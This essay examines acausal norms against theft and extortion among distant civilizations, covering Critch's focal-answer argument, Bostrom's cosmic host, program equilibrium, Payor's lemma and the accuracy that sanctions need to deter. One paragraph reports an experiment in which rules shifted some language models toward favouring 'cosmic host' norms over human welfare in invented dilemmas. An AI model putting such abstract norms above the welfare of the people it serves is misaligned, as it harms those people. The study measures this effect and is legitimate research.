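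2. The case for "stealing is good" is hard to make. In a civilization that openly encouraged theft, everyone would spend heavily on guarding their resources, and long-term plans would suffer. The exceptions seem to require either a civilization with no internal divisions or a different meaning of "stealing".
3. The difference between the two cases is easy to notice, because one is short and general and the other depends on contrived circumstances.
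4. Noticing the difference makes answers converge. Each respondent expects the others to notice it, so the answer with the simpler support becomes the obvious one to give, and the participation effect adds to everyone's confidence.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic answer.

Critch gives a parallel argument that mutually beneficial trade is good, and he thinks questions about whether lying, killing, honesty and healing are good or bad have similarly simple answers. He finds it harder to say whether punishing a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man is good or bad. He guesses that the cosmic answer is "bad", but the question involves sex and maleness, which other civilizations may not have.

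Boundaries are supposed to supply simple norms because they don't depend on an agent's biology or history. In the discussion below the essay, Critch explains that he started with a mathematical description of agents as parts of their environment, each separated from its surroundings by a possibly fuzzy boundary, and came to theft later. He noticed that wherever agents persist over time, there is some tendency to respect their boundaries, "almost tautologically". An agent whose surroundings could freely rearrange its insides would soon stop being an agent. He then looked for ordinary words for moving things across boundaries, and "stealing" was the word for taking something out. Any being able to consider this norm has a boundary of its own, so it has a reason to understand it.

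A definition of stealing that includes the words "without permission" and "destabilizes" may leave nothing to prove. Critch accepts that the first steps are close to trivial and says they need to be, since only a very simple argument is likely to occur to everyone. He is mainly interested in how a simple argument can produce confident agreement. This is a reasonable defence of the verdict against stealing, but civilizations that share the verdict could still disagree about many cases, because they may differ on what counts as permission or on which systems are agents.

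### Running the argument on extortion

Critch says he is "pretty sure" that it is bad, in the cosmic sense, for one civilization to threaten another to take over its resources. He never applies the five steps to this kind of extortion, but he suggests analysing it in the same way as killing or stealing, at a larger scale. He also lists, without detailed argument, a norm for bargaining and consent and against coercive boundary violations. His main example is a civilization that arrives with lethal force, so the argument for distant agents still has to be worked out.

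The first step is stronger for extortion than for theft. In the threat game, a target that gives in transfers 4 units to the threatener, and the two still have 10 units between them. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, 7 of those 10 units are destroyed. Theft is wasteful mainly because people spend resources guarding against it, whereas extortion can also destroy resources directly. Extortion is also more relevant to agents who can never reach each other, since they can make threats but cannot steal.

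The second step is weaker, because it is easy to imagine a civilization that approves of some threats. Human societies threaten thieves with punishment, and most people approve. Separating punishment from extortion requires a baseline, and civilizations may choose different ones. Extortion can also be stable. An empire that collects the same tribute every year from neighbours who always pay doesn't upset anyone's expectations. A definition of extortion that excluded stable patterns, as Critch's definition of stealing does, would exclude the threats that work most reliably.

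These complications also weaken the third step. Theft involves taking something, while a threat involves a conditional intention, a baseline and usually a commitment. An agent that can reason about distant minds would surely understand this, but the argument against threats is longer than the argument against theft, and on Critch's account a longer argument makes a poorer focal point.

The last two steps work about as well for extortion as for stealing. Respondents have to choose between "good" and "bad", and few would expect "extortion is good" to be the popular choice. So "extortion is bad" would probably be the cosmic answer, though this is less certain than it is for "stealing is bad".

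That verdict condemns those who make threats. For threats to become unprofitable, targets also have to refuse them, and "giving in to extortion is bad" is a separate and less obvious claim. The argument that payment encourages further threats is short, but so is the opposing argument that payment prevents the destruction of 7 units. Refusal also benefits the population only above the refusal threshold, which makes the argument for it more complicated than the case against stealing. A civilization could sincerely condemn extortion and still think that victims should pay, as many people do about ransoms.

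### Recognizing a norm, endorsing it and adhering to it

Critch distinguishes three attitudes to a norm. An agent recognizes a norm if it knows the norm is the focal answer. It endorses the norm if it communicates, to others or internally, that the norm is good. It adheres to the norm if it makes some real effort to follow it. A hypocrite endorses a norm without adhering to it. Critch recalls that in communities where he grew up, anyone trying to match the others' answers would have said premarital sex was bad, although most people were having it.

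Almost all agents may recognize a norm that very few of them adhere to. Critch imagines that about 1 per cent of the cosmic population adheres somewhat to "X is good", about 99 per cent has no norm on the matter and almost nobody adheres to the opposite. "X is good" could still be the cosmic answer if its advantages are easy to work out. He also uses "norm" for any statement of the right form, even one that nobody follows, such as a rule in favour of eating uranium with applesauce on Tuesdays, but the norms that matter for threats need adherents.

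The distinction between recognizing a norm and acting on it seriously weakens the argument that threats become rare, because threats stop benefiting threateners only when enough targets refuse them. Even if Critch's argument is entirely correct and every civilization recognizes that extortion is bad, as few as 1 per cent of targets could refuse. Recognition doesn't restrain threateners either. Critch says that violent invasions probably happen, just as stealing and killing do.

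He gives some reasons for agents to follow shared norms as well as recognize them. Following simple and widely agreeable norms makes an agent attractive to more potential partners and spares it the continuing burden of hostile relationships. Doing so may also help the agent's civilization look like a promising partner rather than a danger. These reasons are strongest where others can observe what the agent does. Agents without contact would need some substitute for observation, such as proofs about each other's reasoning.

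One reader objected that if agents were asked whether to follow their own morality or the cosmic answer, the focal answer would be their own morality, because the argument for it is simpler. Critch found this reasonable and argued only that agents should consider cosmic norms among other things. A policy of refusing threats requires more than considering the norm, because a target that merely weighs it against the harm it faces will often give in when the harm is extreme, and a threatener who foresees this can make the harm extreme.

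Recognition still solves part of the problem, because agents who already want to keep whatever standard others would keep can identify that standard from a focal answer. Critch also suggests that the participation effect could lead more agents to want this, as they realize how easily others could reach the same answer. But how many would want it, and how firmly, depends on facts about distant agents that the five steps do not address.

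### Would other civilizations ask the same question?

The computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that agents across the universe would naturally consider the question of stealing. When he programs with AI agents, he constantly shuts down ones that go wrong and reclaims their resources, and the agents do the same to their own sub-agents. He imagines a civilization organized this way, which took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war, and whose countless agents all share the aims of a central superintelligence. Such a civilization might think stealing is good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or it might never think about stealing at all. On this view, humans condemn theft because they can't reliably give other agents their own values, and because the benefit they get from taking things by force is limited.

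Critch questioned whether the example involves stealing. He argued that if a user overrules a program at more than half of its steps, it makes more sense to draw one boundary around both the user and the program. Another reader added that present-day AI agents have no resource boundaries to violate. Critch called this an important point, though it raises the issue of which beings the norm covers. Dai replied that the example was not essential. His main concern was that Critch had picked a question that stands out to humans, and that norms may depend heavily on circumstances. Critch answered that he had reached the question through the theory of boundaries, and that the thought experiment only assumes that everyone is trying to answer the same question. He did not claim that real civilizations are doing so.

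Critch's reply preserves his definition of a cosmic answer, but even if a civilization would answer "bad" when asked, that answer won't guide its behaviour if it never asks. The objection is weaker for extortion than for theft, because any agent that reasons acausally has to consider how others might try to influence it, and threats are an obvious way. But a centrally controlled civilization would have little experience of extortion among its own members, and might treat it purely as a technical problem in dealing with outsiders.

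Another objection concerns theft from outsiders. A civilization that steals only from other groups might agree that "stealing is bad" is the focal answer but think the question is badly framed. It would rather ask about the two kinds of theft separately, and would expect the natural answers to be "stealing from our own group is bad" and "stealing from outsiders is good." Critch agrees that it is important to divide questions in different ways, but he rejects the second answer. He argues that groups belong to a larger system, and that theft between them harms that system just as theft between individuals harms a group. He allows that if the question were which kind of theft is better, the focal answer might be theft from outsiders. The critic who raised the objection found the argument about the larger system plausible, but pointed out that conditions differ at that scale. For example, law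 enforcement is harder between nations than within them, so destructive habits may be harder to escape.

This objection seems to merit more weight than Critch gives it when agents can never interact. Theft between neighbouring civilizations can ruin both, and a group of civilizations that prevents it may outgrow one that doesn't. Civilizations that can't reach each other don't form a group that can grow or fail in this way. A civilization might well extend a norm to civilizations it can't reach, out of habit or principle, but it wouldn't die out for making an exception. When another reader raised causally disconnected civilizations, Critch answered that the kind of causation relevant to morality will turn out to be computational, so acausal relations would not be a special case. That might show that distant agents matter morally, but it doesn't identify any selection pressure for treating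 them well.

The answer also depends on who belongs to the cosmic population, and Critch suggests a way to make that choice less arbitrary. One starts with any distribution D over possible minds, considers which distributions the minds in D would themselves regard as cosmically general, and averages these to get a new distribution, D′. The process then repeats. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would remain the focal answer at each stage, if the person choosing D didn't rig it.

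A reader worried that the process might end in a "solipsistic attractor", a population consisting almost entirely of agents who think that only they exist. This could happen because solipsists receive weight from other agents but give none back. Suppose outward-looking agents make up 90 per cent of D and solipsists 10 per cent. In each round of averaging, the outward-looking agents give 90 per cent of their weight to their own group and 10 per cent to the solipsists, while the solipsists give all of theirs to themselves. The outward-looking share falls to 81 per cent after one round and below half after six, and it keeps falling.

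Critch replied that solipsism is a poor strategy for a civilization, because civilizations do better when their members recognize that others exist and do useful things. This is a good reason to give solipsists little weight in D. But the averaging has no step where poor strategies die out, so even a small weight grows as long as others give solipsists some attention and get none back. Critch could limit the averaging to a few rounds or add a step that favours successful civilizations, but either choice would affect the answer, and other civilizations might choose differently.

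### Norms from a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers norms that come from the most powerful agents in existence. He uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might include galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligent AI systems, the operators of a simulation in which humans live, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways one could, including an infinite universe that contains infinitely many advanced civilizations.

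Bostrom describes several ways the host's members might come to share norms. Advanced societies might develop towards the same values, leaving few differences to settle. Members who can reach each other might develop norms as humans do. Others might model each other's choices and base their own on what they expect. He doesn't assume that any of this succeeds, and allows that members might conflict or ignore each other. He suggests that even members in conflict might favour a common norm, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

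Critch tries to derive the content of cosmic norms from what helps civilizations flourish, whereas Bostrom says little about their content and recommends humility towards whatever it turns out to be. Bostrom also leaves open whether all civilizations have equal influence or more powerful ones have more. If more powerful ones have more, a norm against extortion would be less secure, because they are often best placed to extort. In Bostrom's account, the host could influence regions it doesn't control by doing something in its own region that matters to agents elsewhere, and making it depend on how it expects those agents to act. A distant threat has the same structure. Depending on the baseline, the host's influence could be trade or extortion.

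Cosmic norms could form through contact, influence or correlation. Civilizations in contact can observe and respond to each other, although long delays may leave them little chance to bargain, and they may be able to check compliance only where their territories meet. A much stronger civilization may influence others' behaviour because this takes fewer resources than governing them. The result may be an imposed rule rather than a norm. Correlation requires no contact, but each side must reason similarly enough that its own choice is evidence about the other's.

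Correlation is the only one of these mechanisms available to agents who can never exchange a signal, and it is also the most speculative. Civilizations might use different decision theories, or start from assumptions so different that they model each other badly. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has argued that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence repeatedly. If he is right, civilizations elsewhere may still be good at reaching their goals but reason in ways that humans would barely recognize. Shared norms among neighbours on Earth, or even among neighbouring stars, would therefore be weak evidence that agents in separate regions would find the same norm.

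The project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* offers some early, limited evidence on this question from language models. Six simulated delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of cosmic norms, amended a set of rules for an AI system, with varying weight given to the cosmic delegate. Several models then received the resulting rules and faced 30 invented dilemmas, in which they could favour human welfare, less suffering or the cosmic host's norms. With the cosmic weight at 90 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent without any rules. Claude Opus 4.6's share rose by only 3 percentage points, and GPT-5.1's fell slightly. Most results come from three runs, and the tests measured how far instructions could shift a model's choices, not whether models would arrive at a norm unprompted. Even if all the models had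 chosen alike, their agreement would have been weak evidence about distant civilizations, because models trained on similar text are not independent reasoners and may have learned the same answer from the same human authors.

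## How agents could rely on each other's compliance without contact

An agent may recognize the norm against extortion and want to follow it, but doubt that enough others will. People usually settle such doubts by watching what others do, but agents who can never exchange a signal would have to settle them by reasoning. Theorists have studied agents that simulate each other, prove theorems about each other, or treat their own choices as evidence of what others will choose.

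Most of the formal work is about the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation can last only if each player's choice depends on the other's.

### Simulating the other agent

The obvious way for a program to predict another program is to run it. Suppose A and B have each other's code, and each wants to cooperate only if the other does. A runs B to see what it will do, but B starts by running A, and that copy of A runs another copy of B, and so on, so no copy ever reaches an answer.

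In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program, εGroundedFairBot, that avoids an endless chain of simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes and extends his proposal. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, they may simulate each other to some depth, but eventually one of the simulated copies cooperates without running a simulation. The copy that was running it then cooperates too, and so on back up to the two real programs. If ε is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations has 19 steps on average and reaches 100 steps less than 1 per cent of the time.

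εGroundedFairBot loses little by occasionally cooperating blindly. A program that always defects against it gets a payoff of 3 in 5 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.15, whereas it would have got 2 by cooperating. Two targets could use the same method to coordinate on refusing threats. Each would occasionally refuse without simulating the other, and otherwise run the simulation and copy what the other did in it.

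A norm has to cover more than two agents, though, and the method is hard to extend to larger groups. With three players, each program has to run two others, and at an ε of 5 per cent every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. After ten rounds there are more than 600. To stop the growth, each program would have to act without simulating the others at least half the time with three players and about 99 per cent of the time with 100, when its behaviour would hardly depend on the others.

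A program could instead simulate only one other player, chosen at random, but this fails in some games. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which two players can defect and a third can penalize either of them. If the third player simulates one of the two and sees it defect, it can't tell whether that player defected first or was responding to the other's defection deeper in the simulation, so it doesn't know which one to penalize.

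Their solution for larger groups gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs the other programs on the same sequence with some of the early numbers removed. This puts every simulated program closer to the end, so the simulations must stop. A simulated program can't detect that it is simulated, because its input doesn't show how many numbers came before.

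Distant agents have no common source of random numbers. They could all compute the digits of pi, but a program that could also compute those digits could detect from the starting point whether it was being simulated, and might behave well only then. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that programs can sustain by comparing code directly. They still obtain cooperation in games where each player's payoff is a sum of contributions from each player's action, but refusing threats isn't such a game if threats stop only after the share of refusers passes 80 per cent.

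Simulation has an advantage when the other program is hard to understand. A large neural network may be easy to run even if nobody can prove anything useful about it. But an agent can't simulate a distant agent this way, because it never receives the other agent's program.

### Program equilibrium and cooperation by proof

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. He considered games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. Two programs are in a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but there are many others, including some in which both players cooperate.

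The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots each get a payoff of 2. If either player submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to change. But two CliqueBots that differ in a trivial detail of notation will defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Civilizations that had never met would almost certainly write their programs differently.

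Barasz and colleagues replace comparing code with searching for a proof. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can also express claims about them. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return.

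Two FairBots also cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because it seems just as consistent for both to find no proof and defect. The result follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which says that if a system can prove □x → x, meaning "if there is a proof of x, then x is true", it can also prove x. Here, x is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". □x → x is provable because FairBot is designed to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. So x is provable too, and both programs cooperate. This works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages or, within limits, different axioms.

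FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it misses a chance to gain 3 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no program can exploit it either.

Most of these results let agents search for proofs of any length, but a real agent has limited time. In *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, Critch (2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with bounded resources. He used it to show that programs that search only for proofs below a certain length can still cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without becoming exploitable. For example, two bounded FairBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough.

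*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) worked out how eight such programs would play against each other and simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. When programs could fully read each other's code, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. A bounded version of FairBot was the only program to appear in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

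All these results assume that the programs can read each other's source code. Barasz and colleagues call this the most artificial feature of their setup, followed by the impractically long computations the setup might require. They ask whether their work implies that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet".

### Payor's lemma

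Critch's case for norms among distant agents relies on a simpler relative of Löb's theorem, due to James Payor. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a post from 2023, uses it to prove cooperation in about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. The lemma is:

If □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.

Its proof needs only two rules about provability. If a statement is provable, it is provable that it is provable. If A → B and A are both provable, so is B. Together, these rules mean that if A → B is provable, so is □A → □B.

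For example, let x be "everyone in the group refuses threats". Then □x → x means that if there is a proof that everyone refuses, everyone refuses. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group with this property trustworthy. The lemma's assumption is that the group will refuse threats if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. The proof runs as follows.

1. x → (□x → x). If everyone refuses, then everyone refuses whether or not there is a proof of it. This is true by logic alone.
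2. □x → □(□x → x). If there is a proof that everyone refuses, there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. This follows from line 1 and the two rules.
3. □(□x → x) → x. If there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, everyone refuses. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. By line 2, a proof that everyone refuses yields a proof that the group is trustworthy, and by line 3 everyone then refuses. The group is therefore trustworthy.
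5. □(□x → x). Lines 1 to 4 prove that the group is trustworthy, so such a proof exists.
6. x. Line 5 supplies what line 3 requires, so everyone refuses.

The argument refers to itself but is not circular. Each member checks one statement about the whole group and doesn't have to work out what a second member thinks about what a third member thinks. The check succeeds because every member is making it.

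### A group that refuses threats

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to three agents. They can use different proof systems, as long as each system includes Peano arithmetic. With threats, each agent would refuse if its own system proved that the group is trustworthy, where "a proof that everyone refuses" now means that all three systems have one. Together, the three agents' rules amount to line 3, so all of them refuse.

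One reader noticed that the statement □x → x is automatically true if no proof of x exists, so an agent that could prove there was no such proof would refuse even if nobody else did. The reader wondered why anyone would adopt such a self-destructive rule. A reply in the same discussion points out that this can't happen, because a consistent system of this kind can never prove that a statement has no proof of any length.

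A more serious difficulty is that x requires everyone to refuse. Suppose one member is known to give in to every threat. Then the other members can prove that x is false. To prove the group trustworthy, they would have to prove that x has no proof, which is impossible, so they don't refuse either. One benefit is that no member can give in while relying on the others to refuse, because then nobody would refuse. But a norm for a very large universe has to tolerate exceptions.

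The lemma works for any statement, however, so x can be weakened to "more than 80 per cent of the population refuses threats". Suppose it is provable that more than 80 per cent of the population share a proof system and will refuse if that system proves □x → x. Line 3 then holds again, and more than 80 per cent refuse, even if the rest always give in. Agents can therefore use a short proof to infer "enough of us refuse" from "enough of us follow this rule". They still need a way to establish that enough of them follow the rule.

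Threateners must also be able to establish that targets will follow the norm and refuse, since a refusal they don't foresee won't deter them. If every agent's program is open to everyone, targets and threateners can rely on the same proof of compliance. Neither can construct that proof if the programs are hidden.

### When nobody can read the code

An agent without contact has at best a probability distribution over the programs that others might be running. Duclaux and colleagues study programs with this kind of partial knowledge. Each program receives a signal about the other, which leaves it with probabilities over the possible programs, and it cooperates if the total probability of those it would be willing to cooperate with is high enough. The researchers vary this threshold and how informative the signal is, measured by the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that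 the signal removes.

Modest knowledge could be enough for cooperation. When programs required a probability of 50 per cent, full cooperation became possible once a signal about the other program's behaviour removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty, or once a signal about the structure of its code removed 7 per cent. When they required 80 per cent, a behavioural signal had to remove 48 per cent. Programs that required certainty needed to know the other program exactly. At each level of caution, every simulated population reached full cooperation above the critical point, and none did below it.

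These figures come from the same eight programs, and both players knew the complete list in advance. Civilizations that evolved separately would have no such list. The sharp thresholds also depend on a convention about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite convention, full cooperation still appears when the signal is informative enough, but there is no longer a single threshold.

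Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that is more relevant to distant agents. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomize are those of the original game without programs. This is because a player can't make its choice depend on a change it can't detect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

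Agents who can't exchange signals seem to be in this position. A civilization might have an excellent general theory of what distant minds are like, but the theory would stay the same whatever program any particular civilization was running. If one of them switched from refusing threats to giving in to them, agents out of its reach would not change their beliefs about it. In the paper's terms, the signal removes none of the uncertainty.

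Hidden policies are less of a problem for threats than for the prisoner's dilemma, because the threat game has two stable outcomes when policies are hidden. In one, the threatener makes its threat and the target gives in. In the other, the threatener expects a refusal and makes no threat, and the target has nothing to gain by switching to a policy of giving in, since nobody is threatening it. Widespread refusal can therefore be stable when policies are hidden, but hidden policies don't give agents a way to reach that outcome or a reason to expect it.

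Some researchers hope to adapt Payor's lemma to agents who are confident, but not certain, of what others will do. Löb's theorem fails in some theories that let a system assign probabilities to its own claims. Payor's lemma assumes less, so it might still hold. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a 2023 post, claims a proof, but its author now stands by only "some of the core intuitions". *Payor's Lemma*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, still says cooperation under uncertainty would follow "if it works out". Even with a successful proof, agents would need a starting belief about how many agents follow the rule.

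### One's own choice as evidence

The result about undetectable changes assumes that one player can switch programs while everything else stays fixed, which is false in the twin prisoner's dilemma because neither copy can switch without the other. Evidential cooperation extends this idea to agents who are similar but not identical. An agent cooperates because its own choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere make the same choice. In 2017, Oesterheld argued for cooperating this way across a large universe.

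Barasz and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who knew each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Others compared such players to two good students who do the same sum and must reach the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and held that knowing the other player thinks in a similar way is enough to justify cooperating. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must also be prepared for opponents who reason differently. He compared a player who ignores this possibility to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly.

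The threat game can show how similar agents have to be before a costly refusal is worthwhile. Suppose threateners know what share of targets refuse, and threaten everyone unless that share is above 80 per cent. The target doesn't know the share, but thinks two values are equally likely. It also regards itself as a typical member of the population, so its own choice is evidence about which value is correct. The table gives the results for several pairs of values, with the harm at 6 units, or 60 in the last row.

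| Possible shares of refusers | Chance of no threats if the target refuses | Chance of no threats if the target pays | Average for refusing | Average for paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 90% | 10% | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| 85% or 50% | 63% | 23% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| 85% or 70% | 55% | 33% | 7.29 | 7.33 |
| 90% or 10%, harm of 60 | 90% | 10% | 4.0 | 6.4 |

In the first row, nearly everyone makes the same choice, so the target's own choice is strong evidence of what others do, and refusing is clearly better. In the third row, most agents refuse whether or not the target does, so a refusal is weak evidence and the target does slightly better by paying. With a harm of 6, refusing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that threats continue to less than two thirds of what it would be if the target paid. With a harm of 60, it has to lower that chance to less than a fifteenth, and even the strong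 correlation in the last row is too weak for that.

Supporters of evidential cooperation often point out that a large universe can make up for weak correlation. If each of a million distant agents could provide a benefit worth 1 unit, and one's own cooperation raised the chance that each would do so by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain would still be 1,000 units. This works when agents trade favours, because each additional partner adds to the expected gain.

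Refusing threats is different, because an extra refuser helps nobody while the share of refusers is below the threshold. If a target's refusal is evidence that 75 per cent of the population refuses rather than 70, threats continue at either level and the average target loses 5.5 units instead of 5.4. A larger population doesn't change this. For refusal to be worthwhile, a target's choice has to be good evidence about whether the share of refusers in the whole population is above the threshold.

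Similar agents also tend to make the same mistakes. If the argument for refusal contains an error, every civilization that finds it convincing will make that error and suffer whatever threats follow. Each would see the others' agreement as confirmation, even though they all relied on the same reasoning.

Causal decision theorists reject this route altogether. Even a target that accepts it may already have learned most of what it could learn from its choice about similar agents by the time it works out that it is inclined to refuse. Actually refusing may then add almost no evidence, while still risking the harm. An updateless agent avoids this problem, but that helps only if many other agents are updateless too.

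### Whether arguments can replace simulations

One sceptical reader of "Acausal normalcy" suspects that bargaining with arbitrary distant partners requires complete, perfectly accurate simulations of them. If so, hardly any agent would have the computing power to do it, and errors in the simulation could ruin the bargain. Critch answers that reasoning about others takes less computation than simulating them. Payor's lemma supports this answer with a self-referential argument that takes only a few lines.

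Critch is right about how much computation the reasoning takes, but the proof is short partly because it starts from line 3, which already describes how the group's members behave. Programs that can read each other's code can check that description. Distant agents would need to derive it from a general theory of which minds exist and how they decide. Using such a theory might take far less computation than running a simulation, but the lemma doesn't include one.

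Another reader argued that such a theory is possible, comparing it to social science. People can predict a good deal about a country from its government and economy without simulating each citizen, and there may be similar regularities among civilizations. The sceptic doubted that such regularities exist across all possible partners.

The sceptic's objection is stronger against individual bargains than against norms. A civilization that wants to trade paperclips for animal welfare has to know that some partner wants paperclips, and roughly how much that partner would do to get them. To rely on a norm of refusal, it only needs to know what share of agents refuse, which it might infer from general regularities.

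The estimate would have to be fairly precise, however, because threats may remain profitable even if a large majority of agents refuse to give in to them. A theory of distant minds could correctly predict that most of them refuse without allowing a target to tell whether enough of them do.

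## What could punish a violator from afar

If so few targets refuse to give in that threats remain profitable, something else would have to deter extortion. No one could reach the violator, so a punisher would have to act in its own region, on something there that the violator cares about. The violator would never see this, so it could deter only a violator that expected the punishment and believed the punishment depended on its behavior.

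### Withholding what the violator wants

The mildest sanction is to stop doing favours. In the trade of paperclips for animal welfare, the animal-lovers could stop making paperclips if they concluded that their partner was an extorter. In "Acausal normalcy", Critch similarly writes that civilizations might promote a norm through embargoes, meaning refusals of certain kinds of trade.

Refusing one kind of trade is a narrower measure than excluding a partner altogether. A civilization that never makes paperclips in return for the end of a threatened harm has a refusal policy, which embargoes only that kind of deal. Exclusion also deprives extorters of honest trades, so it can hurt an extorter even when many of its targets give in.

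A reader of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that exclusion might happen automatically. On this view, the partners in acausal cooperation are all the agents who honestly try to work out and follow the shared norms, and anyone who tries to exploit the norms drops out. The reader compared this to evidential cooperation, in which an agent that decides to exploit others gains evidence that similar agents are doing the same. It should therefore expect less from them, even if nobody identifies it or decides to punish it. But this works only on exploiters who reason much as the cooperators do, because the choices of very different agents provide little evidence about each other.

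### How accurate exclusion has to be

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent can gain 4 units by making threats, and that distant cooperators would otherwise supply it with goods worth 10. The cooperators exclude an agent that makes threats with probability p, and wrongly exclude an innocent one with probability q. The threatener then expects 4 + 10(1 − p) and the innocent agent expects 10(1 − q), so making threats is the worse choice when

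10(1 − q) > 4 + 10(1 − p), which simplifies to p − q > 0.4

If cooperators identify 70 per cent of threateners (p) and mistake 10 per cent of innocent agents for threateners (q), a threatener expects 7 units and an innocent agent expects 9. If q rises to 40 per cent, the innocent agent expects only 6. Threats then become worthwhile, even though the cooperators identify as many threateners as before, because an agent has less reason to behave well when it is likely to be shunned either way.

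The required gap is the gain from threats divided by the value of what the cooperators supply. If threats gain 4 units and the cooperators supply goods worth 100, a gap of just over 4 percentage points would be enough. If the goods were worth only 4 units, even perfect identification would not make threats a losing choice.

Exclusion also works better when some targets refuse. The gain of 4 assumes that the target gives in, but in the earlier threat game the threatener loses 1 unit whenever a target refuses. If half of all targets refuse, a threat made at random gains only 1.5 units on average, and a gap of just over 15 percentage points is enough to deter it. If the gap is 20 points, the threatener loses an average of 2 units to exclusion, and random threats stop being worthwhile once 40 per cent of targets refuse, rather than the 80 per cent needed without exclusion. Fairly unreliable sanctions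 could therefore make up for a large shortage of refusers.

This result depends on how many threats an agent can make. An agent that extorts 4 units from each of ten targets gains 40, which is more than the cooperators could withhold from it. Once it has lost all its partners, the threat of exclusion also no longer gives it a reason to stop at ten. Cooperators could withhold more from worse offenders, but never more than they would have supplied.

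Mistakes also hurt the cooperators. Suppose that 5 per cent of agents make threats, p is 80 per cent and q is 20 per cent. The gap of 60 points is ample, but the cooperators correctly exclude 4 per cent of the population and wrongly exclude 19 per cent. More than four in five of the agents they exclude are innocent. If the sanction deterred everyone, every remaining exclusion would be a mistake, yet the cooperators would have to keep the policy to keep deterring threats.

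### Predicting a breach that nobody can see

In human law, p and q would describe how well the police and courts detect crime. Distant agents can't detect a breach, so they have to use general knowledge of minds to predict which agents would make threats.

In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a speculative essay published on April Fools' Day, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might simulate different combinations of values in different contexts to learn which other superintelligences would make good bargaining partners. It might find, for example, that 70 per cent of civilizations with a certain history and set of values become extorters. Cooperators could then exclude every civilization with that history and those values.

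That policy would exclude many extorters but deter none of them. A civilization of the suspect type would lose its partners even if it made no threats, so its p and q are equal. Duclaux and colleagues' result about undetectable changes implies the same, because nobody can make a sanction depend on a change they can't detect. Knowing which types of agent tend to extort helps cooperators choose partners, but deterrence requires predictions that vary with each agent's own choice.

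Such predictions are possible if the predictors understand an agent's reasoning well enough that they would have predicted a different choice had the agent been going to make one. An agent that accepts evidential reasoning would then treat its decision to make threats as evidence that others had foreseen it. If it believes predictions about agents like itself are right 75 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, the gap between p and q is 50 points and the sanction deters it. At 65 per cent accuracy the gap is 30 points, which is too small. With these payoffs, accuracy must exceed 70 per cent. A causal decision theorist who considers the predictions already settled would make the threats regardless.

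An accuracy of 70 per cent is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the predictors have never encountered the individual minds whose decisions they must predict. It is more plausible given that a distant threat influences its target only if the target can foresee it. An agent that hides its disposition from everyone therefore can't extort anyone, and whatever allows targets to anticipate a threat should also help cooperators identify the agent making it.

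This argument is weaker against extreme threats. If the threatened harm is 60 units and the demand is 4, a target has reason to comply once refusing raises the chance of harm by about 7 percentage points, whereas exclusion needs a gap of 40 points to deter. Targets may therefore be sure enough of a threat to give in while cooperators are still too unsure who is making it to deter anyone. A target may also need to know only that some agents of this kind exist, but exclusion deters only if it falls on the agents making the threats.

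### Who would pay to punish

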